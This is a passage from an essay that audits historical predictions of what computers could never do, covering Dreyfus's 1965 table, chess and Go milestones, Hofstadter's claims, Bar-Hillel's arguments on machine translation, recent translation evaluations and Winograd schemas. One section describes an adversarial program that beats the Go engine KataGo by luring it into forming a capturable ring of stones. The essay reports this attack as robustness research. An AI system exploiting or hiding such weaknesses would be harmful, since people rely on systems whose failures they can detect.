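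The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In November 2025, a page for Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed another market, with the same title as Barnett's question, at 55%. The sites attract different people and reward them differently, and the dates don't match exactly. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, forecasters predict the year in which a system capable of passing exists, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone entering a machine. That makes it a better question for learning about machines, but someone has to judge what an untested system could do.

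### How a rule goes wrong

A machine can meet the pass mark because it has already seen the test. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 70, and a model can answer 60% of questions that are new to it. If 30 of the questions and their answers were in its training data, it may get all 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72. Researchers call this contamination, and it can affect any fixed set of published questions, including Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The remedy is to write new questions after the model's training ends and compare its scores on the old and new ones.

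Live conversation is harder to contaminate because the interrogator can ask anything, but in practice people ask much the same things. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They also gave the models recent news and, in the student study, the current psychology courses, since the human witnesses would know these. Supplying this information is reasonable if the test measures imitation, but the rule should specify whether it is allowed.

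A machine can also reach the pass mark by a shortcut, without the ability that the test was supposed to measure. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The persona may have worked partly in the same way, since GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without it. Jones and Bergen reply that style alone can't explain the wins, because the machine had to seem more human than the real person next to it. They also concede that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old. A further trial could give both witnesses the same instructions, pay interrogators for correct answers and let them practice first. It is unclear whether expertise would help, since participants who knew more about language models were better at spotting them in the 2023 study, but not consistently in the later ones.

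The last danger is that people tighten the rule once they have seen the result. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Large language models pass the Turing test* responded to the 2025 results by insisting on stricter conditions. Others have proposed new tests. In The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered a "Turing-AGI Test". CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that proposes asking instead whether an AI suits its role, empowers the people who work with it and benefits society. These may well be better tests, but they count as new claims, just as a remark about go made after the chess match does, and they don't change the verdict on the old one.

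A rule still needs some way to correct real mistakes. The terms of Kapor's bet allow changes only if a rule proves inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence. The last ground is the risky one, because after a narrow pass Kapor's side could argue that any test a chatbot can pass must have missed what Turing meant. An auditor can guard against this by accepting a correction only if its proposer would have wanted it whatever the result, and by publishing the verdict under both the old and new wording.

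## Worked example: Dreyfus's 1965 table, chess and Go

Hubert Dreyfus's claims are easier to audit than those of most skeptics because he published a table. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged how far digital computers could go in each. The report grew out of a talk he gave at RAND in August 1964. Much of it is a response to Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In substance, the table is as follows.

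| Area | Games | Language and proof | Patterns | Prospects for a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Memory games, such as naming countries | Word-by-word translation | Rigid patterns, recognized by reflex | Good |
| II. Non-formal: depends on unstated meaning and context | Riddles | Translating a natural language | Varied and distorted patterns | "totally intractable" |
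| III. Simple formal: explicit and calculable | Nim, checkers | Theorems in decidable mathematics | Simple rigid patterns, such as a typed page | Good |
| IV. Complex formal: explicit, but too big to calculate out | Chess, Go | Theorems in undecidable mathematics | Complex patterns in noise | "amenable to only a small extent" |

The problem-solving line of Dreyfus's table puts "structurable problems" that call for insight in Area II. That entry goes in the log of rejected claims because it doesn't specify a task that anyone could watch a machine perform.

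The other entries in Areas II and IV qualify as threshold claims. Dreyfus wrote that significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing example was the human brain. He offered the activities in Area II as the milestones Paul Armer had asked for, and contended that no digital computer could reach them. He gave no dates, but "never, on a digital computer" is a fair reading for Area II. Area IV is harder to code because "a small extent" does not define a passing score.

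### What Dreyfus thought computers lacked

Dreyfus based the table on how people do these things. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and then worked through what would happen if he pushed a pawn and the bishop retreated. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". Simon and his colleagues had estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. He proposed that cues from all over the board stay at the edge of attention and make one area look promising. He called this fringe consciousness, the first of his three human forms of information processing. He also asked why, if a fast unconscious search had found the rook, the player would switch to slow conscious counting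 instead of letting the search finish.

His second form is the ability to tell the essential from the accidental. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had described a program that planned logic proofs by ignoring minor details at first. To build it, they sorted twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the sorting was the step that required insight, and that the programmers had done it themselves before the program ran.

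The third form, ambiguity tolerance, is the ability to make a meaning as precise as the situation needs and no more. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close, if a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away, if one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Dreyfus believed that a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word in a passage before it could settle the meaning of any, which is circular. He argued that recognizing complicated patterns takes all three abilities together. People can tell that an unfamiliar painting is a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, without a list of features that all Cézannes share.

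He also argued that adding more facts would not help, because a machine that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. For example, someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarreled with the owner.

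Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, replied at length. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, compared the circle of meanings to a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither unknown can be found before the other, but a schoolchild can find both together (x = 100, y = 1). A person betting on the races also overlooks things and sometimes loses to somebody better informed. Papert used the term "superhuman human fallacy" for faulting machines for falling short of a standard that no person meets.

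Both replies show that Dreyfus had not proved anything impossible, but they don't establish whether anyone in 1968 knew how to write the programs. Papert admitted that machine translation had run into difficulties.

### Chess

According to Dreyfus, chess programs had hardly improved in nine years. A group at Los Alamos had produced one that played badly on a six-by-six board, and its successors played about as badly on a full board. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, "and the world championship tournament is only two years away."

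In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A newsletter for AI researchers then printed the game, adding only Dreyfus's own words about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs and had not made a prediction.

He was right about the wording, since the sentence is in the present tense and a later program could not make it false. But he had also used the weakness of those programs as evidence that "the boundary is near", and Mac Hack is relevant to that claim. Papert posed a dilemma. If Mac Hack was a significant development, digital computers had passed the supposed boundary within about two years. If it was not, the boundary lay beyond the level at which most people play chess, and researchers learned very little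 from calling it near.

The game against Dreyfus is poor evidence of Mac Hack's strength. He later called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, describes him as "simply a beginner". Tournament results are more useful. *MacHack Attack* records that the program scored half a point out of five in its first tournament and received a rating of 1239, which is weak but well within the range of people who enter tournaments. Later in 1967, by ChessBase's account, it beat a player rated 1500 and won a prize in Class D, one of the lower rating classes. On a lenient reading, in which the threshold is amateur chess, these results show that machines crossed it in 1967, regardless of the Dreyfus game.

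Retellings have made Dreyfus sound rasher than he was. The anthropology blog CASTAC reports that he believed a computer could not beat a human, "even a child", but in 1965 he wrote that a child had beaten one particular program. Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years* reproduces a magazine item that summed up his paper as claiming that computers "can't, and won't" do what Simon had predicted. The item apparently dates from just before Simon's ten years ran out.

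Dreyfus's most general claim about chess is in the third part of the report. He argued that a program must discard some moves without examining them to keep the search manageable, and that a person might see the winning idea among the discarded moves. He concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He immediately added that for chess this was only a practical objection, because a machine could in principle calculate the whole game.

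Taken literally, the claim is almost impossible to refute, since a single game is enough to satisfy it. On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws, as Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) reported. Kasparov's one win is consistent with Dreyfus's sentence. However, the sentence could also be true of any two strong human players, so it does not distinguish people from machines. It is better to enter it separately, as an open claim with little content, and to use victory over the world champion in a match as the strict threshold for chess, which machines crossed after 31 years.

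Deep Blue won by the method Dreyfus had least faith in, analyzing some 200 million positions a second. Chess programs of its kind scored positions with simple formulas, in which a pawn was worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stood. This method does not resemble zeroing in. Dreyfus had asked whether the speed of computers could "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant techniques, and answered that only experiments could determine how far this would go. He had also noticed that wherever anyone had compared the two, programs without clever shortcuts did at least as well as programs with them. But he guessed wrongly, from about a decade of results on very small computers, that the method had nearly reached its limit.

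Papert had identified the weak point in that guess, which was arithmetic. Dreyfus put checkers in Area III partly because a program could supposedly explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. A checkers player has about seven legal moves on average. Even with only five, the number of sequences twenty moves long is

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion,

and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years for each turn. No checkers program worked that way. Checkers programs, like chess programs, had to settle for a partial search, so the two games differed in degree. A large enough gain in speed could therefore do for chess what it had done for checkers. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

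### Hofstadter's different claim

Douglas Hofstadter's speculation about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is often grouped with Dreyfus's doubts, but it has a different logical form. Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He explained that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. If asked for a game, such a program might reply "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

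Write D for "it is a digital computer", C for "it can beat anyone at chess" and G for "it has general intelligence". A strong version of Dreyfus's claim is

if D, then not C,

and Hofstadter's is

if C, then G.

Dreyfus claimed that a digital computer could not beat the world chess champion, while Hofstadter claimed that any machine that could would also have general intelligence. If no machine had ever beaten the champion, Dreyfus's claim would still stand and Hofstadter's would be untested. If the first machine to do so could also converse well and give opinions on poetry, Dreyfus would have been wrong and Hofstadter right. Deep Blue was a digital computer that beat the champion but could do nothing else, which counts against both claims.

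Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved by the event" even before Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov. He wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won. Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or even what checkmate is. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". A careful auditor would wait for Deep Blue's match victory in May 1997, because "anyone" in Hofstadter's prediction includes the champion, and would record a waiting time of 18 years.

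Davis also defended Hofstadter. He took Hofstadter's real subject to be the ability to step outside a system and look at it from above, and he thought Kasparov had won by doing this when he found and exploited the program's weaknesses. Kasparov's defeat the next year removed that piece of evidence. Davis had already written that his point about abstraction would survive even if a later program beat the best human. Writing this before the defeat counts in his favor, but he was defending the book's theme, and the conditional Hofstadter wrote is still false.

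### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, a reporter asked Go enthusiasts how long it would take computers to beat humans at their game. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton who played Go: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer, and that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. The reporter himself wrote that if a computer defeated a human champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

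The timing and the consequence come from different people, so the auditor needs two entries. Hut made a hedged forecast and stated no consequence. The reporter stated something close to a sufficient condition, though "a sign" is weaker than proof.

The article gave numbers for the difficulty. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 200. After discarding unpromising lines, a chess computer looking fourteen moves ahead might consider 50 or 60 billion possibilities, which would take Deep Blue four or five minutes. The same depth in Go would leave about ten thousand trillion:

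10¹⁶ / (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or roughly a year and a half for one move.

The size of the Go search does not by itself support an estimate of a century. The search is about 180,000 times as large as the one for chess, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. If computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, they would close the gap in about 26 years, by around 2023. The estimate of a century had to depend on a second difficulty, which The New York Times also described. Even after such a search, a program would have no good way of scoring the positions it reached. Counting territory is a poor guide, since a single stone can turn a winning structure into a captured one. Experts sense whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning safe from capture, but programmers could not write down how experts do this. David Fotland gave his program, one of the strongest, about 1,100 patterns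 and 200 strategic ideas, and it still lost to ordinary players.

Hut and Fotland described much the same obstacle as Dreyfus, whose table lists chess and Go as needing "global intuition and detailed counting out".

AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, got past the obstacle by learning instead of having its programmers state what experts sense. As The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army* (2016) explained, the programmers trained neural networks (programs made of many simple adjustable units) on millions of moves by human players, then had the program improve by playing against itself. They combined the networks with a search that sampled possible continuations instead of trying them all. Dreyfus's phrase describes this design well, since the networks supplied the intuition and the search did the counting out. He correctly identified what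 strong Go required but underestimated how much of it digital computers could supply.

AlphaGo's first public success was a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion. Science News' *Machine triumphs in strategy game* reported it in January 2016 and cited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said many researchers had thought a win over a top player was still five or ten years away. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* says experts had considered even 2030 optimistic. Hassabis was announcing his own company's success and *Discover* names no experts, so both reports are weak evidence of what specialists in computer Go believed. If they are roughly right, people still expected to wait years for a result that had already arrived, although their error was much smaller than in 1997.

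Hut's hundred years turned out to be less than nineteen. He told The New York Times, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction". The same reporter wrote that his own earlier sentence about AI becoming as good as the real thing "doesn't seem so true anymore". He quoted Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, who said that AlphaGo could recognize patterns only on Go boards, could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. DeepMind weakened part of that objection by the end of 2017 with AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning method, though it trained a separate network for each.

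In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program stronger than any human player. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker because it played so oddly. In the best-known version of the attack, it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and slowly surrounds it, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to do this himself and won 14 of 15 games in early 2023.

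The discovery doesn't reverse the 2016 crossing, because the claim was about beating a human champion and a machine had done that. It does lend some support to Dreyfus's broader statement about games that people can win and machines cannot, which looks better for Go in 2023 than it did for chess in 1997. He said machines lacked overall awareness of the board, and anyone who can see the whole board can see that the ring is in danger. But people needed a computer to find the weakness, and KataGo remains far stronger than any human who doesn't know the trick.

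### Coding the other rows

For the remaining entries, the auditor has to supply nearly everything Dreyfus left out. Often the best available date is a year by which machines had clearly done the task. The table marks these dates with "by".

| Entry | Lenient version | Date | Strict version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Plays at amateur tournament level | 1967 | Beats the world champion in a match | 1997 |
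| Go | Plays at strong amateur level | 2008 | Beats a top professional on even terms | 2016 |
| Riddles | Answers clues that depend on wordplay | 2011 | Guesses new riddles as well as a good human solver | Probably by 2026 |
| Translation | Gives a usable rough version of ordinary text | By 2016 | Matches a professional | Depends on the pass mark |
| Distorted patterns | Recognizes faces in everyday photographs | By 2016 | Matches people on heavily distorted pictures | 2021 |
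| Patterns in noise | Finds some complex patterns that people miss | By 1965 | Matches people on very noisy pictures | 2021 |
| Theorems in undecidable mathematics | Proves some theorem in such a field | By 1965 | Proves an important theorem that had defeated mathematicians | By 2026 |

The lenient date for Go is the year the program MoGo beat a professional after receiving a nine-stone head start. For riddles, it is the year IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!*, where many clues depend on puns. A strict coder could object that the show also rewards fast buzzing, and that solving a riddle takes more than understanding a pun. Today's chatbots probably meet the strict threshold too, but there is no agreed test for dating when they first did.

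By 2016 anyone with a smartphone could get a rough translation between many languages, and photo software could sort pictures by the faces in them. The New York Times called the results "imperfect and often clumsy", which is good enough to meet the lenient versions of the thresholds. Dreyfus already allowed that machines could translate word by word, so the lenient translation threshold has to require more than a mechanical dictionary. The strict version is hard to specify because of Bar-Hillel's arguments about context, on which Dreyfus relied heavily.

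The strict dates for both kinds of pattern are based on work by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who showed people and neural networks the same blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures. In 2021 they reported that the best networks did better than people on most of the tests. The people saw each picture for only a fraction of a second, so a demanding coder could choose a later date.

Two lenient versions are not thresholds, because machines had met them before Dreyfus published. Dreyfus himself wrote that machines could recognize certain complex patterns that human perception forces people to leave out. By 1960 several programs were also finding proofs of particular theorems in the predicate calculus, a system of logic that is undecidable. Papert pointed out that mathematicians have no general procedure for undecidable fields either. Only the strict version is a claim about machines, and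 machines have since met it.

Any average waiting time depends on which column it uses. For chess, the lenient waiting time is two years and the strict one is 31, so a figure from only one column mostly reflects a choice about wording.

### Did Dreyfus mean all digital computers?

All these dates depend on counting the threshold as crossed when any digital computer crosses it, whatever its program. Dreyfus's best defense is that by "digital computer" he meant only a computer running the programs of his day, in which people wrote out the rules and symbols by hand.

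Muehlhauser reads the limits in Dreyfus's 1965 report as applying to hand-written rules, not to all digital computers. He expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but came to think the report's criticisms were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He thinks Dreyfus's wording was loose, since Dreyfus makes the narrower scope clear elsewhere in the report and other people at the time used "digital computer" just as narrowly. Muehlhauser did not set out the case in detail, and he admitted that he could never know how the report would have struck him without knowledge of the next fifty years.

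The most helpful evidence for the defense is a passage that Dreyfus quotes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In a 1961 discussion, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". No single component of such a machine would have a simple, easily described function, and the machine would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes a modern neural network fairly well. The later history of translation also fits, because engineers made their breakthrough when they stopped trying to state what understanding a language consists of and had computers learn correspondences from existing human translations.

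Neural networks run on digital computers, which undermines this defense. The components that lack a simple function are numbers in a program, while the hardware still carries out one exact operation after another. Dreyfus's limit applied to the hardware. He wrote that the digital computer "by definition" lacks ambiguity tolerance, and he looked forward to "non-digital automata" in the long run. He repeated the point in a 1967 article that Papert quotes, saying that intelligent behavior "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer".

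Dreyfus also granted that a digital computer could, in principle, simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He dismissed this in practice because nobody knew the brain's equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. His argument does not cover a digital computer running a network that is only loosely like a brain and learns its own settings from examples. Papert did not expect much from such networks either. He classed people who hoped that intelligence would emerge from "randomly connected" or "self-organizing" machines as romantic extremists, at the opposite end from Dreyfus.

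Dreyfus's wording therefore supports the broad reading, in which all digital computers count. The narrow reading improves on the theory he published, but an auditor can still report it as the stricter alternative, since it counts only machines that succeed with rules people wrote. Under that reading, AlphaGo and the systems that learned to translate and to recognize pictures no longer count against him. Deep Blue still does, because its programmers supplied its chess knowledge and relied on speed for the rest. Chess is the only entry in his table on which he was too pessimistic under both readings.

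## Translation, common sense and image recognition

Much of what Dreyfus wrote about translation came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who thought one short sentence could show why computers would never translate as well as people. Later skeptics set puzzles about pronouns and photographs for a similar reason. People handle all of these with everyday knowledge they hardly notice they have.

### The box in the pen

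*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), an appendix to Bar-Hillel's survey of machine translation, uses the example sentence "The box was in the pen." In the example, Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" could mean either a writing instrument or a children's play enclosure. Other languages generally have separate words for these, so a translator has to choose. Anyone who knows English chooses the playpen without effort, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

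He explained that readers can tell which pen is meant because they know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. The passage doesn't give the sizes, and neither did any dictionary or program of the time.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested resolving an ambiguous word by looking at the words on either side of it, and at more of them if necessary. Bar-Hillel replied that more text helps only a reader who can already understand it. He gave the examples "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." A program that chooses the writing instrument whenever it finds "inkstand" nearby interprets "pen" correctly in the first sentence but not in the second, although both contain the same words.

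Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Besides storing many facts, the machine would have to infer others. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People work these things out when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do so in the same circumstances. Macklovitch (1995) likewise stressed that choosing the right meaning of "pen" requires reasoning about sizes as well as knowing them.

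Most of this still looks right. The weak step is the last one, where Bar-Hillel went from "nobody has a serious proposal" to "no imaginable program". He knew of one alternative, machines that learn, and that approach eventually worked. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), an article for the *Times Literary Supplement*, mentions speculation about translating with such machines and dismisses it as premature at best.

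Bar-Hillel also made his boldest forecast in the 1962 article. It seemed "quite certain" to him and a growing minority of colleagues that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He added that he was not qualified to discuss literary translation. Two years earlier he had been less consistent about timing. His main survey called high-quality automatic translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", while the appendix ruled it out only for "the foreseeable future".

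Bar-Hillel had softened somewhat by 1971. That year Lehmann and Stachowitz, in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, reported on an inquiry for the US Air Force into whether the goal made sense as he had defined it. They were hopeful and recommended funding research on the grounds that "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". Bar-Hillel took part but remained less hopeful. He wrote in his contribution that quality depends on the user and the situation, so a translation may satisfy one reader and fail another. This relaxed the standard but did not answer his argument about "pen". The change was also smaller than it may seem, since he had accepted in 1960 that rough output was good enough for many purposes.

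To judge Bar-Hillel's claim about the "pen" sentence, an auditor needs new sentences of the same kind, because he expected that a programmer could get "pen" right with an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example. His own sentence is also useless as a test now, because linguists have discussed it in print for more than sixty years and those discussions have ended up in training data. He placed the problem before translation proper, at the stage of working out what a word means, so tests in English alone can count as evidence. The best dated evidence is the Winograd schemas described below, a set of English puzzles on which a program first scored 90% in 2019. On that evidence, machines crossed the threshold after 59 years. An auditor who requires an actual translation might choose 2023, when chatbots such as GPT-4 could routinely handle sentences like this.

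### Professional quality

Bar-Hillel's standard for translation as a whole was the output of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes. He explained that this was what he meant by 100% quality, and that he was "comparing averages only".

In March 2018 a group at Microsoft announced that it had reached this level for news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately they conveyed the Chinese. The best machine averaged 69.0, a new professional translation 68.5, and the human translation originally supplied with the test 62.1. The gap between the two human translations was thus much larger than the gap between the better one and the machine.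 Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or subjects.

In August, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) rebutted the parity claim. Professional translators compared the same machine's output with the same human translation, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole articles. On accuracy, leaving out ties, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons, which is not significantly different from half, and in 104 of 178 article comparisons, which is significantly more than half. On the quality of the English, they preferred the human version for both sentences and articles, and more strongly for articles.

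For example, one six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated each sentence separately and gave the app three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable in an isolated sentence, but a reader of the whole article would be confused.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) also re-examined Microsoft's claim under conditions meant to be fairer. Test sets for Chinese-to-English translation often include articles first written in English, which was a known problem. The supposed human translation is then the English original, while the machine has to translate a Chinese translation back into English. Läubli and colleagues avoided this by using only articles originally written in Chinese.

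The rebuttal defeats the claim of parity, but Bar-Hillel's forecast still fails, because he wrote that machines would never *approach* professional quality. Even when they saw whole articles, the translators preferred the machine's version for accuracy in 37% of comparisons, which surely counts as approaching it. On this lenient reading of the 1962 sentence, machines crossed the threshold in 2018, after 56 years.

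Matching professionals on whole documents took longer. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems on newly collected texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported scores by professional annotators who saw each passage within its document. For example:

| Languages | Best machine | Human translation |
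|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Of the 15 language pairs with a human translation, machines were alone in the top group in nine and shared it with the human in one, English to Korean. The human was alone in the top group in the other five. One of the nine machine wins, English to Maasai, is worthless because the annotators found both translations nearly unusable, giving the best machine 9.8 out of 100 and the human 9.6.

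The other wins are more convincing, with some reservations. Kocmi and colleagues point out that professionals produced the human translations, but these may not have been edited as carefully as a publisher or a court would require. Annotators also have their own preferences, and one person gave all the scores for Czech to German.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) raised a more serious doubt. It tested documents assembled from passages by different translation systems, so that names and style could change from one passage to the next. Ten professional translators scored these mixtures and ordinary English-to-Korean translations using the method that WMT had used for most languages. The ordinary documents averaged 86.1 and the mixtures 86.9. Yet the inconsistency was easy to see. When raters in a separate check were asked which of two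 passages was the work of one consistent translator, they chose correctly 87.3% of the time. The scoring method averages the scores of individual passages, so it has no place to record that a document is inconsistent as a whole.

The 2018 claim failed because translations were inconsistent across a document, and passage scores can't show whether the best systems of 2025 still had this problem. They may not have, since many of them could translate a whole document at once. Repeating the 2018 comparison of entire articles with current systems would give much better evidence than another round of passage scores.

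Automatic scoring is no substitute for human judgment of translations. In 2025 one system had the best automatic scores for all but one language pair, but it was not the outright winner for any pair when people judged it, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar scores. *REBEAL* (2026) tested how errors in the human translations used as answer keys affect automatic scoring. When the keys contained wrong names or other entities, two common scoring methods reversed the order of 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

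The same caution applies to an early result from the 2026 conference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the entries and had no human judgments to check the ranking against. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while those that people made by correcting a draft had the best average, 1.3. If machines wrote the drafts, as is usual in this kind of work, the top-ranked translations came from the partnership of machine and human editor that Bar-Hillel had recommended. In 1962 he thought that such a partnership might occasionally do better than a translator alone.

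As a challenge, Bar-Hillel had also offered to make up Russian sentences, or find printed ones, that any program offered in the near future would turn into gibberish or a plausible mistranslation. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) did much the same on a large scale. More than 300 contributors supplied 3,456 texts and other items in 109 languages, each with a rule describing the mistake to look for. They could submit an item only if at most two of about ten systems got it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42% of a selection of the hardest items, and Google Translate passed about 2%.

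One item reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold that record. This is the same kind of error as taking "pen" to mean a writing pen in the sentence about the toy box. When Zouhar and colleagues showed models the rules beforehand, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules gave the answer away, but the size of the increase suggests that the models often had the knowledge and failed to use it unprompted, which was Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs.

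These items were chosen to expose failures, but he was comparing averages. They show that his objection still describes real errors, but give little evidence of how often those errors occur in ordinary work. If one accepts the scoring method, systems crossed the strict version of his threshold in 2025 for ten of the 15 language pairs, matching an average professional on whole documents. That result is not settled, and none of these evaluations used the scientific Russian-to-English texts he mostly had in mind.

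### Hofstadter against Google Translate

Weeks before Microsoft's announcement, Douglas Hofstadter published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in *The Atlantic*. He gave the program an English passage about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. A French speaker would add "à lui" and "à elle" to distinguish the owners. In a German passage about universities after the First World War, Google Translate turned a statement that women scientists were out of the question into one that scientists "did not question anyway".

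Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not someday translate novels and poems admirably, but thought they would first have to be as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, which he called "still extremely far away". As with chess, he claimed that a machine able to do the task must have a mind rather like ours. He said he would concede if a translation engine produced a witty and moving novel in rhymed English verse.

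Chatbots could correctly translate Hofstadter's passage about the couple by 2023, so the wait for his easy examples was about five years. His larger threshold, literary translation, is harder to check. Literary texts scored higher than any other kind in the 2025 evaluation, but the English source was an amateur story from a fan fiction site. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that annotators who look for errors may reward a translation that has none but lacks a voice. An auditor should therefore leave the literary threshold open.

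### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that resembles Bar-Hillel's inkstand pair. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. A typical schema is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small. What is too small?

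The answer to the first is the trophy, and the answer to the second is the suitcase. Changing one word reverses the answer. A reader can't work out either answer from the grammar and has to know that a thing fits inside another only if it is smaller.

Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, which rewards deception. A chatbot can rely on jokes and changes of subject, and judges may disagree about whether it succeeded. A Winograd schema has one right answer that any English-speaking adult can give. Levesque also tried to exclude schemas that a program could solve by shortcuts. He rejected a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. He also rejected one about a fast racecar, because a program could learn from text that racecars and speed go together. He expected that if the schemas were chosen carefully, access to a large body of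 English text "might not help much".

In a fuller paper the next year, Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be showing behavior that we would call thinking in people. Like Turing, they left open whether it would really be thinking. Their claim is close to a sufficient condition, so it qualifies as a threshold claim.

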